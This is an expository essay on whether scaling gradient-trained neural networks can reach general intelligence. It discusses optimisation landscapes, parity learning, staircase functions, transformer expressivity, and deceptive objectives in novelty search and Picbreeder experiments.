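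Amodei concedes that it is puzzling how much more text models need than people do. He suggests that pretraining falls somewhere between a person's learning and the evolution that made that learning possible, so comparing it with a childhood is unfair. He also thinks the current combination of broad training and learning within a long prompt "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He gives that outcome a 90% chance within ten years. Most of his remaining doubt about the technology concerns tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

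His "one method" is fairly broad. The fifth item on the list covers both predicting text and pursuing a goal for reward, so adding reinforcement learning to a language model is consistent with his hypothesis. Today's models give much less support to the strong version if it means text prediction alone. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, many of them built on reinforcement learning, have started to match and overtake pretraining in the amount of computation they use. The leading laboratories are therefore no longer testing how far text prediction can go by itself.

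### From expressible to findable

A more abstract argument lies behind both versions. It doesn't depend on text, or on any particular scaling curve.

1. Gradient descent is a way to find programs that meet a specification. The loss is the specification, and each setting of the parameters is a program.
2. A large network can express a vast range of programs. If a computer could in principle do what a human mind does, then some large enough network can express a program with human abilities.
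3. Refining the search therefore improves access to all of these programs, including those with abilities of a new kind.
4. So refining this one method can lead to general intelligence.

This argument is why its supporters are unmoved when a critic lists things that current models can't do. Improving a steam engine gives a better steam engine, but gradient descent is more like a factory that makes whatever machine is ordered. In the later essay, Gwern goes as far as to call intelligence "sufficient compute applied to search over programs".

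The weak step is from 2 to 3. Training won't necessarily find a program just because the network can express it. Take a network that should output 1 for a single secret string of 60 binary digits and 0 for every other string. One artificial neuron can express this function. But there are about a billion billion possible strings, so a billion random training examples will almost certainly not include the secret one. The network learns to output 0 every time and reaches a loss of practically zero. No improvement to gradient descent would help, because the data don't identify the right program.

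That case is contrived. In more interesting cases, the data identify the right program, but following the gradient of the loss doesn't lead to it. Theorists have proved that gradient descent can fail in this way. Gwern raised the general worry in 2020. Many procedures can solve any problem in theory, given a computer larger than the universe, and universality alone doesn't show that gradient training is more practical than they are.

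The philosopher Daniel Rothschild argues in *The New Associationism* (2026) that language models, image generators and game-playing agents all learn in basically the same way, by making a guess, getting a graded correction and adjusting. This supports the idea that one mechanism can produce a wide range of capabilities. But he also points out that almost any problem can supply some kind of feedback, and that learning depends on whether the feedback is precise and tractable enough. With text, the correct next word is already in the data. In other cases the system has to compute its own targets, and it took ingenuity to work out how. Rothschild thinks that faster hardware and more data would have achieved little without this work, and that the architectures mattered too.

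Step 3 is therefore true only with help from the design search, which has to find a usable specification and a suitable architecture for a program before refining gradient descent can reach it. The argument can still succeed, because it requires only that one program with general abilities be findable. Human writing and behaviour contain many traces of such abilities, so it is reasonable to hope that the data point towards such a program. The generality of the method can't establish that they do, because that depends on what the world is like.

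### Keeping the method and adding parts

Google DeepMind has long been associated with a more cautious position. In 2020 Gwern ascribed to it a "weak scaling hypothesis", according to which researchers would have to find the right algorithms piece by piece, with the mammalian brain as a guide, and scale each piece. DeepMind's 2026 report instead takes the large pretrained model as given and examines what it still lacks.

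They report a "relatively broad consensus" that today's language-model recipe is not enough for human-level AGI, even when the trained model gets extra reasoning time, document retrieval and tools. They say the missing ingredients include working memory, nearly unlimited context, continual learning and robust decision-making in interactive environments. They call these *evolutions* of the paradigm and expect some to be necessary. A *paradigm shift* would be more dramatic, such as a completely new architecture or optimisation procedure. They think shifts are nearly impossible to predict, and likely to come when the evolutions reach their limits. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay published in November, still treats scaling and paradigm shifts as separate routes.

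The distinction between an evolution and a shift is useful, but it is less firm than it looks. Part of the report's test for an evolution is that a large community is already working on it with frontier-scale models. By that test, an unpopular idea counts as a shift until enough people take it up, and then it becomes an evolution even though the idea hasn't changed. The examples are not clear-cut either. The report lists explicit world models among the possible shifts, but discusses robust internal world models as part of the current paradigm's evolution. It also treats Mamba, a sequence architecture that could replace the transformer's attention mechanism, as an evolution. LeCun's programme could be classed as either.

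The same trouble arises with Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was one of the most influential believers in scaling. In November 2024, as The Obsolete Newsletter recounts, he told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and that "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." A year later he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that research was now returning. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report, says he still expected more scale to bring progress, though probably not leaps like those of the past decade. He thought current models had a fundamental fault, which was that they generalise far worse than people. Amodei disagrees about the plateau and said in 2026 that pretraining was still giving gains, but both men run companies that benefit if investors believe them.

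Sutskever still sees value in scale. In July 2026 his company, Safe Superintelligence, announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, reportedly including a $5 billion investment, and he said the company now had research worth scaling. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) describes this research as entirely different from today's language models, with a learning mechanism more like the brain's. Yet according to an Israeli report, *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (גלעד, 2026), the company's product is meant to overcome the memory limits of existing models and let them adapt to a user in real time. Those goals are on DeepMind's list of evolutions. Whether the route is new depends on how the system learns, and the company had published no research by late August.

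Gwern, too, has moved some way towards the weak version. In the later essay, Gwern writes that deep learning has begun to look like the final paradigm, but also asks why networks need so much more data than people do. Gwern proposes training enormously oversized networks on small, varied datasets in relatively few, very large steps, in the hope that they will fail to memorise the data and have to generalise. Gwern rates this idea "unlikely" in the essay's header. If it worked, it would be a major change in how people scale networks, though they would still be using gradient descent.

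### What would count against the weak version

An obvious objection is that if memory, continual learning and reinforcement learning all count as additions to the method, then anything else that works might count too, and the weak version of the claim can never be shown to be false.

Defenders of the view that refining one method is enough have to say in advance what the method is. For deep learning, one reasonable definition is that most of the learning must happen through gradient descent on some loss. The system may use a calculator, a database or a proof checker, but its general abilities have to depend mainly on what the network learned. A future AGI that got its abilities from an automatic search for programs, and used a neural network only to read images, would not count as a success for deep learning, because its reasoning would still work if the network were replaced with another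 image reader.

Such a machine would not quite refute the weak version, which is only that refining gradient-trained networks *can* reach general intelligence. A rival method could get there first even if this one would also have worked. There would be stronger evidence against the weak version if laboratories made all the promised additions and some ability named beforehand still failed to improve. They would have to build lasting memory and continual learning into gradient-trained models, train them by reinforcement on a wide range of tasks, and increase computation by several more factors of ten.

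Amodei's interview with Patel suggests a possible test. Patel asked when an AI that had worked with him for six months would be as good as a human video editor who had done the same. Amodei guessed one to three years, with about even confidence, and was at least 95% sure it would happen within ten. He also saw a good chance that continual learning would be solved within a year or two. If models in 2036 have the extra parts and vastly more computation but still gain little from six months in a job, the weak version will have failed a test set by one of its most confident supporters. A defender could reply that the right part is still missing, but would be conceding most of what the critics claim if nobody can say what that part is or how gradient descent would learn to use it.

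## Whether gradient training gets stuck

A large network may be able to express a program with general abilities, but gradient descent still has to find it. The most familiar worry is that training will stop too early at a local optimum, which researchers call a local minimum because training lowers a loss. In practice, larger networks mostly have less trouble with these traps, even though their losses have more complicated shapes and might seem likely to contain more of them.

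### Why many dimensions help

With one parameter, a point where the slope is zero is usually a minimum, where the loss curves up on both sides, or a maximum, where it curves down on both sides. With N parameters, a point where the slope is zero in every direction is a local minimum only if the loss curves up along all N separate directions. If a fair coin decided each direction, this would happen with probability 2^(−N), which is one in four for two parameters and about one in a million for twenty. For a million parameters, the probability would have some 300,000 zeros after the decimal point. Practically every such point would be a saddle point, where the loss still curves down in at least one direction.

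The N curvatures are not independent like coin flips, because they are the eigenvalues of a single matrix, the Hessian, which records how the slope along each parameter changes as each parameter moves. Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, calculated the probability that all N eigenvalues are positive when the entries of a symmetric matrix are random. It falls roughly as e^(−0.275N²), because the eigenvalues repel one another like electrically charged particles on a line, which makes it hard to squeeze them all onto the positive side. For N = 100, the probability is about 10^(−30) with independent coins and about 10^(−1,200) with the random matrix. In this model, dropping the independence assumption makes minima even rarer.

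The assumption that the coins are fair is a bigger problem. At the lowest point of the loss no direction leads down, so the odds must depend on how low the point is. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) uses a result by Bray and Dean about random smooth functions of many variables. Among points with zero slope, those with a higher loss have a larger share of directions that lead down, and exceptions become exponentially rare as N grows. A weaker version of the coin argument therefore still holds. Nearly all the points where training might get stuck at a high loss are saddles, and most true local minima have a loss close to the best achievable.

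Dauphin and colleagues also tested real networks, since a network's loss is not a random function. They trained a small network with one hidden layer on shrunken images, then located points of zero slope with Newton's method, which converges to saddles as readily as to minima. As in random functions, points with a higher loss had more directions leading down. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only small networks.

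Saddles can still slow training a lot. Suppose the loss near a saddle, relative to its value at the saddle, is (x² − 0.01y²)/2, and training starts at x = 1 and y = 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 1.001. After 50 steps, x and the loss are both nearly zero. But y needs about 6,900 steps to grow to 1, and by then the loss has fallen only another 0.005. Someone watching the loss would probably conclude that training had reached a minimum, which is the mistake Dauphin and colleagues warn about.

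Random sampling in SGD perturbs the parameters, and momentum carries part of the previous step into the next one. Lavie and colleagues regard the two together as an effective way to escape saddles. Noise also means that a search need not stay stuck forever. *Distribution of hitting times for dissipative random dynamical systems* (Galatolo and Chrétien, 2026) proves that, for an idealised version of SGD, the average time to reach a very small target region is roughly the inverse of the fraction of time an endless run would spend there. If that fraction is one in a thousand, the search needs about a thousand steps. If it is one in 10^20, the search needs about 10^20 steps, which is too many to run in practice.

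### Real traps, and how extra neurons remove them

Poor local minima do exist. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) trained small networks to imitate a target network of the same kind. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The network's output is the total across its neurons. The trained network had as many neurons as the target, so it could have matched the target exactly, with zero loss. They also calculated the loss exactly over the whole distribution of inputs, so a shortage of data could not explain any failure.

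Gradient descent was run from 1,000 random starting points for each size of network. With 6 neurons, 0.3% of the runs ended in a local minimum that was not the global one, and with 20 neurons, 94% did. A computer-assisted proof confirmed that these were local minima and not saddle points where training was slow. In the six-neuron case, five neurons each nearly matched one target neuron, and together they also produced part of the sixth target's output. The remaining neuron pointed away from the sixth target. To match it, that neuron would have to turn around while the other five stopped producing part of the sixth target's output, and every small step towards that increases the loss.

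Networks caught in these traps perform better than the failure rates suggest. The loss at the six-neuron trap is 0.025, whereas a network that ignored its input and always gave the average answer would have a loss of about 1.02. The trapped network therefore accounts for almost 98% of the variation in the target's output. For 20 neurons the figure is about 99%. The loss at these local minima is close to the lowest possible, much as we would expect from the random model.

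A few spare neurons also made a great difference. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a false minimum.

| Neurons in the target | Imitator of the same size | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |

A network with more parameters than its task needs is overparameterised. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) explains part of the effect by proving that, for several infinite families of these false minima, adding one or two neurons turns them into saddles. The designer in the earlier example did the same thing by adding v to a model that could only multiply by w. However, the failure rate with one extra neuron rises steeply with the size of the target, so two may not be enough for larger targets. Safran and Shamir did not test networks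 of more than 20 neurons.

### Very wide networks

When a network is wide enough compared with its number of training examples, theorists can sometimes prove that gradient descent reaches the lowest possible loss. The best understood case is what Lavie and colleagues call the lazy regime. The network has so many parameters that each needs to move only slightly, and over such short distances the network's output changes almost linearly with the parameters. The squared loss then behaves like a single valley, with no separate, higher valleys where training could get stuck.

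A lazy network barely changes its internal features and learns by reweighting the ones it started with. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) cites proofs that deep networks in this regime do no better than shallow ones. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the learning of new features, which is how we would expect new abilities to form. It also doesn't obviously apply to language models, which usually have fewer parameters than training tokens.

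Even reaching the lowest training loss doesn't guarantee good performance on new data, because many parameter settings may share that loss. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient descent with drawing random settings until one fits the training data, using matrix factorisation as a simplified stand-in for a neural network. As the network got wider, the guessed settings became no better on new data than settings drawn without looking at the training data, while gradient descent still did well. Greater depth, by contrast, made guessing work. So for wide networks, at least, gradient descent does something useful beyond minimising training loss.

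The belief that poor minima seldom stop large networks is based more on long experience than on proof. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about the field but acknowledge that networks train better than classical theory can guarantee or explain.

### Paths between solutions

If we train the same network twice from different random starts, we get two quite different settings of the parameters. Along the straight line between them, the loss rises and then falls, as if each lay in its own valley. Draxler and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, searched for curved paths between pairs of trained image classifiers that kept the loss as low as possible. The loss was essentially flat along the paths they found, although the error on new images rose slightly.

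Garipov and colleagues reported similar paths the same year, and researchers now call this mode connectivity. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) attributes it to the resilience of trained networks, which often keep working after random disturbances such as switching off some of their units. Under suitable assumptions, this resilience guarantees a low-loss path made of ten straight segments.

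These results are evidence against the view that training ends in one of many isolated minima. But the paths connect solutions that training had already found and that were about equally good. They can't rule out bad minima, and moving from one good solution to another brings no improvement.

SGD does not usually travel along these paths either. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) offers an explanation. Farther from the solutions that training finds, the loss along a path stays level, but it typically rises more steeply to either side. Noise in SGD keeps pushing the parameters sideways, which raises the loss more where the sides are steep. The resulting corrections drive the parameters back towards the part of the path where the sides are less steep, so training can hardly ever follow a path even when no increase in loss blocks it.

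### When the gradient carries no signal

Training can also fail without reaching a local minimum. Suppose each input is a string of 50 random bits, and the correct answer is whether ten particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. This is called a parity problem. The network isn't told which ten bits matter, and there are 10,272,278,170 possible sets of ten.

A nearly correct set of bits predicts the answer no better than chance. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, the correct answer is the product of the ten hidden bits. Suppose the network has found nine of them and one wrong bit. When we multiply its guess by the correct answer, each of the nine shared bits is multiplied by itself and gives 1, leaving the product of the missing bit and the wrong bit. That product is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so the guess is right exactly half the time. The same is true of every other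 wrong set, so the landscape is one of Minsky's mesas, flat except for a single spike at the correct set.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved that if the target is equally likely to be any of M uncorrelated candidates, the part of the gradient that depends on which candidate is correct has a mean square of at most G²/M. Here G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. The bound holds for any architecture. With 10 billion candidates, this part of the gradient is typically no more than a hundred-thousandth of G. Averaging over more examples reduces the sampling noise only as the square root of their number, so distinguishing this part from the noise would take about 10 billion examples.

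In their experiment the hidden set could be of any size, and once the input reached about 30 bits, the network did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training. They concluded that training failed because the gradient contained almost no information, not because of local minima or saddle points.

SGD can solve smaller cases. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tried strings of up to 30 bits in which up to four hidden bits determined the answer. All 15 of their main network designs found the answer within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of runs, given a suitable learning rate. Accuracy usually stayed near chance for a long time and then rose sharply. The gradient contained a weak signal about which bits mattered, and SGD gradually amplified it. Lucky guessing doesn't explain the rise, because a random search would sometimes succeed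 early, and none of a million runs did.

The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the string's length, with an exponent proportional to the number of hidden bits. Three hidden bits among 50 leave only 19,600 candidates, and SGD copes. With ten, the same gradual process would take far too long. (Leslie Valiant's theory of evolvability, which treats evolution as a form of learning, puts parities out of evolution's reach for much the same reason.)

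A different method, Gaussian elimination, solves the original problem easily. Each example gives one equation about which of the 50 bits belong to the hidden set, and elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations, needs only slightly more than 50 of them. This is a good argument for replacing gradient training on the noiseless problem. But if a small fraction of the answers are wrong, elimination no longer works, and researchers believe that every method then needs a number of steps comparable to what SGD needs. Cryptographers have built schemes on that belief.

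### Footholds

A network that can't learn a task from the final answers alone may learn it if it is also trained on intermediate answers. In another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each example was a group of small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down. The correct answer depended on whether the number of downward-sloping lines was even or odd. When the network was trained only on the final answer, it learned more slowly as the groups grew, and once the groups were large enough, it made no progress in 20,000 steps. When the researchers also gave it the direction of each line during training, it learned the task within 2,500 steps.

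Sometimes the task itself supplies the help. Abbe and colleagues studied functions such as

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

where each x is a bit with the value +1 or −1. The last term is a parity of three bits, and alone it would give a learner no clue until all three were right. But x₁ by itself is correlated with the whole sum, so gradient descent picks it up first. Once the network has x₁, it can improve by combining x₁ with one more bit, and only x₂ helps. From x₁x₂ it is again one bit to x₁x₂x₃. Abbe and colleagues call this a staircase. With ten terms and 50 bits, the learner has to distinguish 50 candidates, then 49, and so on down to 41, which makes 455 in all instead of 10 billion.

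"The Staircase Property: How Hierarchical Structure Can Guide Deep Learning" trained a five-layer network on 30-bit inputs to compute a ten-term staircase, a sum in which each term multiplies the previous one by a new variable. It trained an identical network on only the last term, the product of ten variables. The first network learned its task almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order, while the second learned nothing. The paper also proves that a network can learn such staircases in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The proof covers any function with a moderate number of terms in which each term of two or more variables contains another term with one variable fewer. It applies to a modified procedure that trains one layer at a time, whereas the experiment used ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

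Real tasks may have missing steps. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define the leap of a function as the largest number of new variables that the learner must add at once, if it takes the terms in the best order. The staircase above has leap 1, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2, and a parity of ten bits has leap 10. They conjecture that for inputs with d variables, training time grows roughly as

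d^max(leap, 2)

Ignoring constants, d = 50 gives 2,500 training steps for a leap of 1 or 2, and about 10^17 for a leap of 10. They proved a version of this for two-layer networks under extra assumptions. In their analysis, training moves from one saddle to the next, leaving each one when it finds the next group of variables. Long plateaus that look like local minima can therefore be pauses before training finds the next group.

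The top term is equally complicated whether or not the lower ones are there. Gradient training may thus reach a difficult ability if the data also reward easier abilities that lead up to it. Text seems fairly good in this respect. It contains short sums as well as long ones, and Gwern's account of a language model learning letter frequencies, then spelling, then sense sounds rather like a staircase. But nobody has shown that text has a step towards every ability people care about. (An objective can also reward steps that lead away from the goal, which is a separate difficulty.)

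Other methods do not always need the lower steps. Suppose we remove the bottom half of a staircase whose top term is the product of all the variables. A purpose-built program can start from that top term, which is always present, and find the next one down by trying each product that omits one variable. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that ordinary networks trained by gradient descent cannot learn these functions efficiently. If they are right, the difficulty again comes from the training method rather than the problem.

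### A universality theorem

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) seems to rule out such limits. It proves that if some algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples in polynomial time, then a neural network of polynomial size, trained with SGD for a polynomial number of steps, can learn it about as accurately. These classes include the noiseless parities that the networks above failed to learn.

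The proof builds a network that imitates the rival algorithm. The starting weights are chosen, not drawn at random, so that some serve as memory and the rest make each SGD update carry out the algorithm's next operation. Feeding in the examples then runs the algorithm, which for parity could be Gaussian elimination. The designer needs to know the target's class of functions in advance, but not the target itself.

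SGD's use of one example at a time matters because each update then depends on that example's exact bits. If each step instead averages over a very large batch, with a little noise, the update mainly reflects correlations, which for parity are zero unless the set of bits being tested is exactly the hidden one. Abbe and Sandon proved that under those conditions no starting network can be trained to learn parity when the number of hidden bits grows with the length of the string.

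The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect that ordinary training will find these solutions. Somebody must already have the successful algorithm and build it into the network, so the difficult part is done in the design search, before training begins. Practitioners start from random weights and give no unit in a layer a special job, and Abbe and Sandon conjecture that polynomial-size networks with random weights do fail on targets that have almost no correlation with what the networks compute at the start. They also concede that there may be no practical reason to replace a general algorithm with SGD in this way. The theorem does show that nobody can prove a general limit on deep learning without a further assumption, such as a random start or noisy gradients, so in Papert's terms it removes a Turing Barrier but not the Theory Barriers.

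### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Training cannot find a program that the network is unable to express. A transformer processes all its input tokens in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain why theorists compare a transformer to a circuit of logic gates whose depth does not grow with the input. The relevant class of circuits, TC⁰, has AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input.

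TC⁰ circuits can compute parity, and so can a two-layer transformer. Hidden parities are difficult because the right program is hard to find, even though a transformer can express it. A fixed-depth transformer probably cannot compute whether two stations are connected on an arbitrary railway map, because the route may pass through any number of intermediate stops. *Let Me Think!* (2025) derives this limit from standard assumptions in complexity theory. The assumptions are necessary because theorists know very little about what TC⁰ circuits cannot do, and *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) describes the search for stronger bounds as a major open question.

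Extra width would not help much. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a fixed-depth transformer would probably have to grow wider faster than any polynomial to escape TC⁰. But its depth need only grow as the logarithm of the input's length to solve the railway problem, because each round can join pairs of known routes and so double the length covered. Ten rounds cover more than 1,000 stops and 20 cover about a million, so a model with 100 layers would be deep enough for any map likely to come up. The limit matters more for tasks whose steps nobody knows how to combine in this way, such as running an arbitrary computer program.

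Some evidence of trouble with long chains comes from a 2021 finding about Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Its success rate on chained text-editing operations fell by a factor of two to three with each additional operation, according to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026). At a factor of 2.5, five more operations would cut the success rate almost a hundredfold.

A transformer can get around the limit by writing down intermediate steps. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for another pass through the same layers, so a long calculation no longer has to fit into one pass. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports that with a polynomial number of such steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. This is a large gain in what the model can express, and it requires no change to the layers.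 If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, however, the transformer stays within TC⁰.

Written steps can also supply missing signal. Suppose the training examples for the ten-bit parity include a running tally that starts with the first hidden bit and adds one more at each step. Each new entry depends only on the previous entry and one input bit, so the learner chooses among at most 50 candidates at a time. But someone who knew the hidden bits had to write those tallies. If the model is rewarded only for the final answer, it has to find useful steps by itself, and until it does, the reward gives it almost no information.

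Poor local minima seldom stop a large network from learning, but a lack of intermediate signal can stop a network of any size. Critics who think gradient training is heading for a dead end could best support their view by naming an ability for which neither the data nor the rewards give credit for partial success. To show that a change of method would help, they would also need a method that works without that credit, as Gaussian elimination does for parity.

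## Whether improving a score can lead away from the goal

Gradient descent fails on ten-bit parity because the loss carries almost no signal. A search can also fail when the signal is clear but leads away from the goal. In the landscape of ten positions, position 3 is six times higher than position 6 but three steps further from the main peak. A search that accepts only improvements will stay at position 3 and never reach that peak. Researchers use the term "deception" for cases like this, where candidates that score better are further from the real solution.

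The term "deception" comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program improves a population of candidates by random mutation and selection. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that deception threatens ambitious goals in general. Its example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when the wearer pulls. To get free, the wearer must first push both fingers further in, which would lower a score that measured how far the fingers had come out.

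Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A search that follows an objective keeps the candidates that score best on it.
2. It therefore reaches a distant goal only if the stepping stones, the intermediate results it needs on the way, also score well.
3. The stepping stones to an ambitious goal often look nothing like it, and nobody knows in advance what they are.
4. So a score that rewards closeness to an ambitious goal will often throw away what the search needs to reach it.

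The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is closer to a rule of thumb than a proven fact. Standard remedies for deception, such as keeping the population diverse or sometimes accepting a worse candidate, still depend on the misleading score. Training on a sequence of easier tasks can also work, but only if the designer already knows which intermediate steps lead to the goal.

### Rewarding what is new

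Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, drops the objective and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. It measures the novelty of a behaviour x by its sparseness, the average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of past behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. The designer chooses k and the measure of distance. Candidates with high sparseness become parents of the next generation, and any candidate whose sparseness exceeds a set threshold joins the archive.

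For a robot in a maze, the behaviour might be the place where it stops, and the distance might be the square of the gap between two stopping places. Suppose k is 3. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end, with neighbours 1, 2 and 2 units away, scores (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. A robot that stops in an unexplored corridor, with neighbours 10, 12 and 15 units away, scores about 156. The second robot ranks higher even if the dead end is right beside the goal.

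A similar problem can arise when a robot is learning to walk. If the objective rewards falling as far forward as possible, a robot that throws itself forward may score well early on, but this is a poor start for walking. Novelty search rewards each new way of falling, but these soon run out, and then a robot can do something new only by staying upright for a while.

Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search is faster than trying every program because there are far fewer behaviours than programs. Many different networks steer a robot into the same corner, for example, and novelty search treats them all as one behaviour. Their networks also start small and gain connections over the generations, so simple behaviours tend to come first.

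### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea by evolving small neural networks to drive a simulated robot through a maze. The robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest wall and four that showed the direction of the goal. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing a short straight-line distance from the goal, one rewarded novelty, and a control version chose parents at random. Everything else was the same. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

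| Maze | Closeness to the goal | Random selection | Novelty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 2 of 100 | – | 5 of 100 |

On the medium map, deception only slowed the search. Rewarding closeness to the goal took 56,334 evaluations on average, compared with 18,274 for novelty search. On the hard map, where the search has to explore much further from the goal before finding the way through, rewarding closeness was no better than choosing parents at random.

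So a sensible score can be useless. But the experimenters built the hard map to be deceptive, so its results don't show how common such problems are. Scoring the robot by its distance from the goal along the corridors would also have removed the deception, because every step on the right route would have counted as progress. However, only someone who already knows the route can calculate that score, so it can't be used for a goal that nobody has reached.

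Novelty search also gets some help from its designers, who decide what counts as a behaviour. A robot's final position is a good choice for a maze. When Lehman and Stanley instead treated all robots that finished at the same distance from the goal as having behaved alike, novelty search solved the hard map in only 11 of 40 runs. Losing detail about position did much less harm. When they recorded only which of 16 squares a robot finished in, the search took about three times as long but still usually succeeded.

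The version with two walls removed shows a more serious limit of novelty search. The robot could now wander out into empty space, where it could keep reaching new spots without learning anything about corridors. Novelty search solved this map in 5 of 100 runs, not significantly more than the 2 solved by objective-based search. Its success in the closed maze had depended largely on the walls, because a robot there could do something new only by learning to navigate. It's hard to say what would provide a similar constraint in a search for general intelligence.

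Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, put a person in charge of the same kind of maze search. The person picked promising robots and could run short novelty searches to produce more. This found solutions three to four times faster than novelty search alone. A good search seems to need some way to judge which new things are worth pursuing, which novelty alone doesn't provide.

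### Breeding pictures

The best-known demonstration of that sense is Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 to about 2016. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose one or more as parents, which the site mutated to make the next 15. They could publish the images they found, and others could continue breeding from those. A small neural network produced each image by taking each pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and giving its colour.

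Most such networks draw meaningless blobs, but visitors to Picbreeder found skulls, butterflies, cars and thousands of other interesting images without having to aim for them. One lineage that ended in a car had passed through a face, an eye and a frog, and a search that rewarded likeness to a car would probably not have kept the frog. The best-known skull took 74 generations. When Woolley and Stanley made finished Picbreeder images the target and ran the same evolutionary algorithm automatically, it could not find them again.

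Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt the site and replaced the visitors with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. Each run in their main experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 2,000 breeding sessions. They scored each archive on how well its images matched 1,824 everyday nouns and how much they varied in appearance and meaning. Higher scores are better in every column.

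| Who made the choices | Match to everyday objects | Variety of appearance | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| The model, default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

With default settings, the model's images were almost as recognisable as people's but hardly more varied than those produced by random choice. The model kept returning to a few forms, and an archive could contain dozens of trivial variations on one of them. Giving it more of its own history did not reliably help. In one setting, it published huge numbers of near-identical images of soda cans seen from above.

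Giving the model one of 1,000 short personality descriptions at the start of each session closed about three-quarters of the gap between the model and people in how varied the images looked. The slightly higher figure for variety of meaning overstates the improvement, because 10–20% of the images in archives with many personalities were noisy patterns that nobody could interpret, and these seem to have received very varied captions.

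This is some evidence that a model trained on what people have made does not automatically learn their sense of what to explore next. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and the newer Gemini 3 Pro, which did worse, both date from 2025. And if changing the prompt makes that much difference, the repetition doesn't seem to reflect a firm limit of the training method.

### A target that gradient descent can reach

So far, all the failures of objectives have involved evolution by mutation. Gradient descent does much better with the same kind of target. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes using SGD to train a network from random weights to match the colour of every pixel in the Picbreeder skull. The result looked identical to the original. Earle and colleagues note that evolution towards a single target fails on Picbreeder images, whereas gradient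 descent on a network with a fixed layout works well.

Whether an objective is deceptive therefore depends on which moves the search can make. A longer stride, for example, would free the climber from position 3, and "resemble this skull" misleads one search but works well for another. An evolutionary algorithm tries random changes and keeps those that immediately improve the score, while gradient descent calculates a useful change to all the weights together, so the maze results don't carry over to deep learning without further argument.

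The design still matters. The network that evolved on Picbreeder was an irregular web of connections, and SGD could not reproduce the skull on it. Kumar and colleagues first had to rearrange it into regular layers that computed the same thing, then discard its weights and train from scratch. (SGD also succeeded with more standard units, so it did not depend on the unusual ones that evolution had chosen.)

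SGD was also trained to copy a finished image of a skull. People had already found the image, and the training data gave the correct colour for every pixel. Kumar and colleagues loosely compare this to training a language model on the output of human minds. Gradient descent is very good at matching something that already exists, but the experiment does not show whether it would have discovered the skull.

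### The same skull inside two networks

Kumar and colleagues were more interested in the two networks' internal structure. Because each network only colours a grid, they could display what each neuron does as an image. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and particular neurons correspond to the shape of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the SGD network, the layers contain irregular patterns, and the two sides form a symmetrical skull only at the output.

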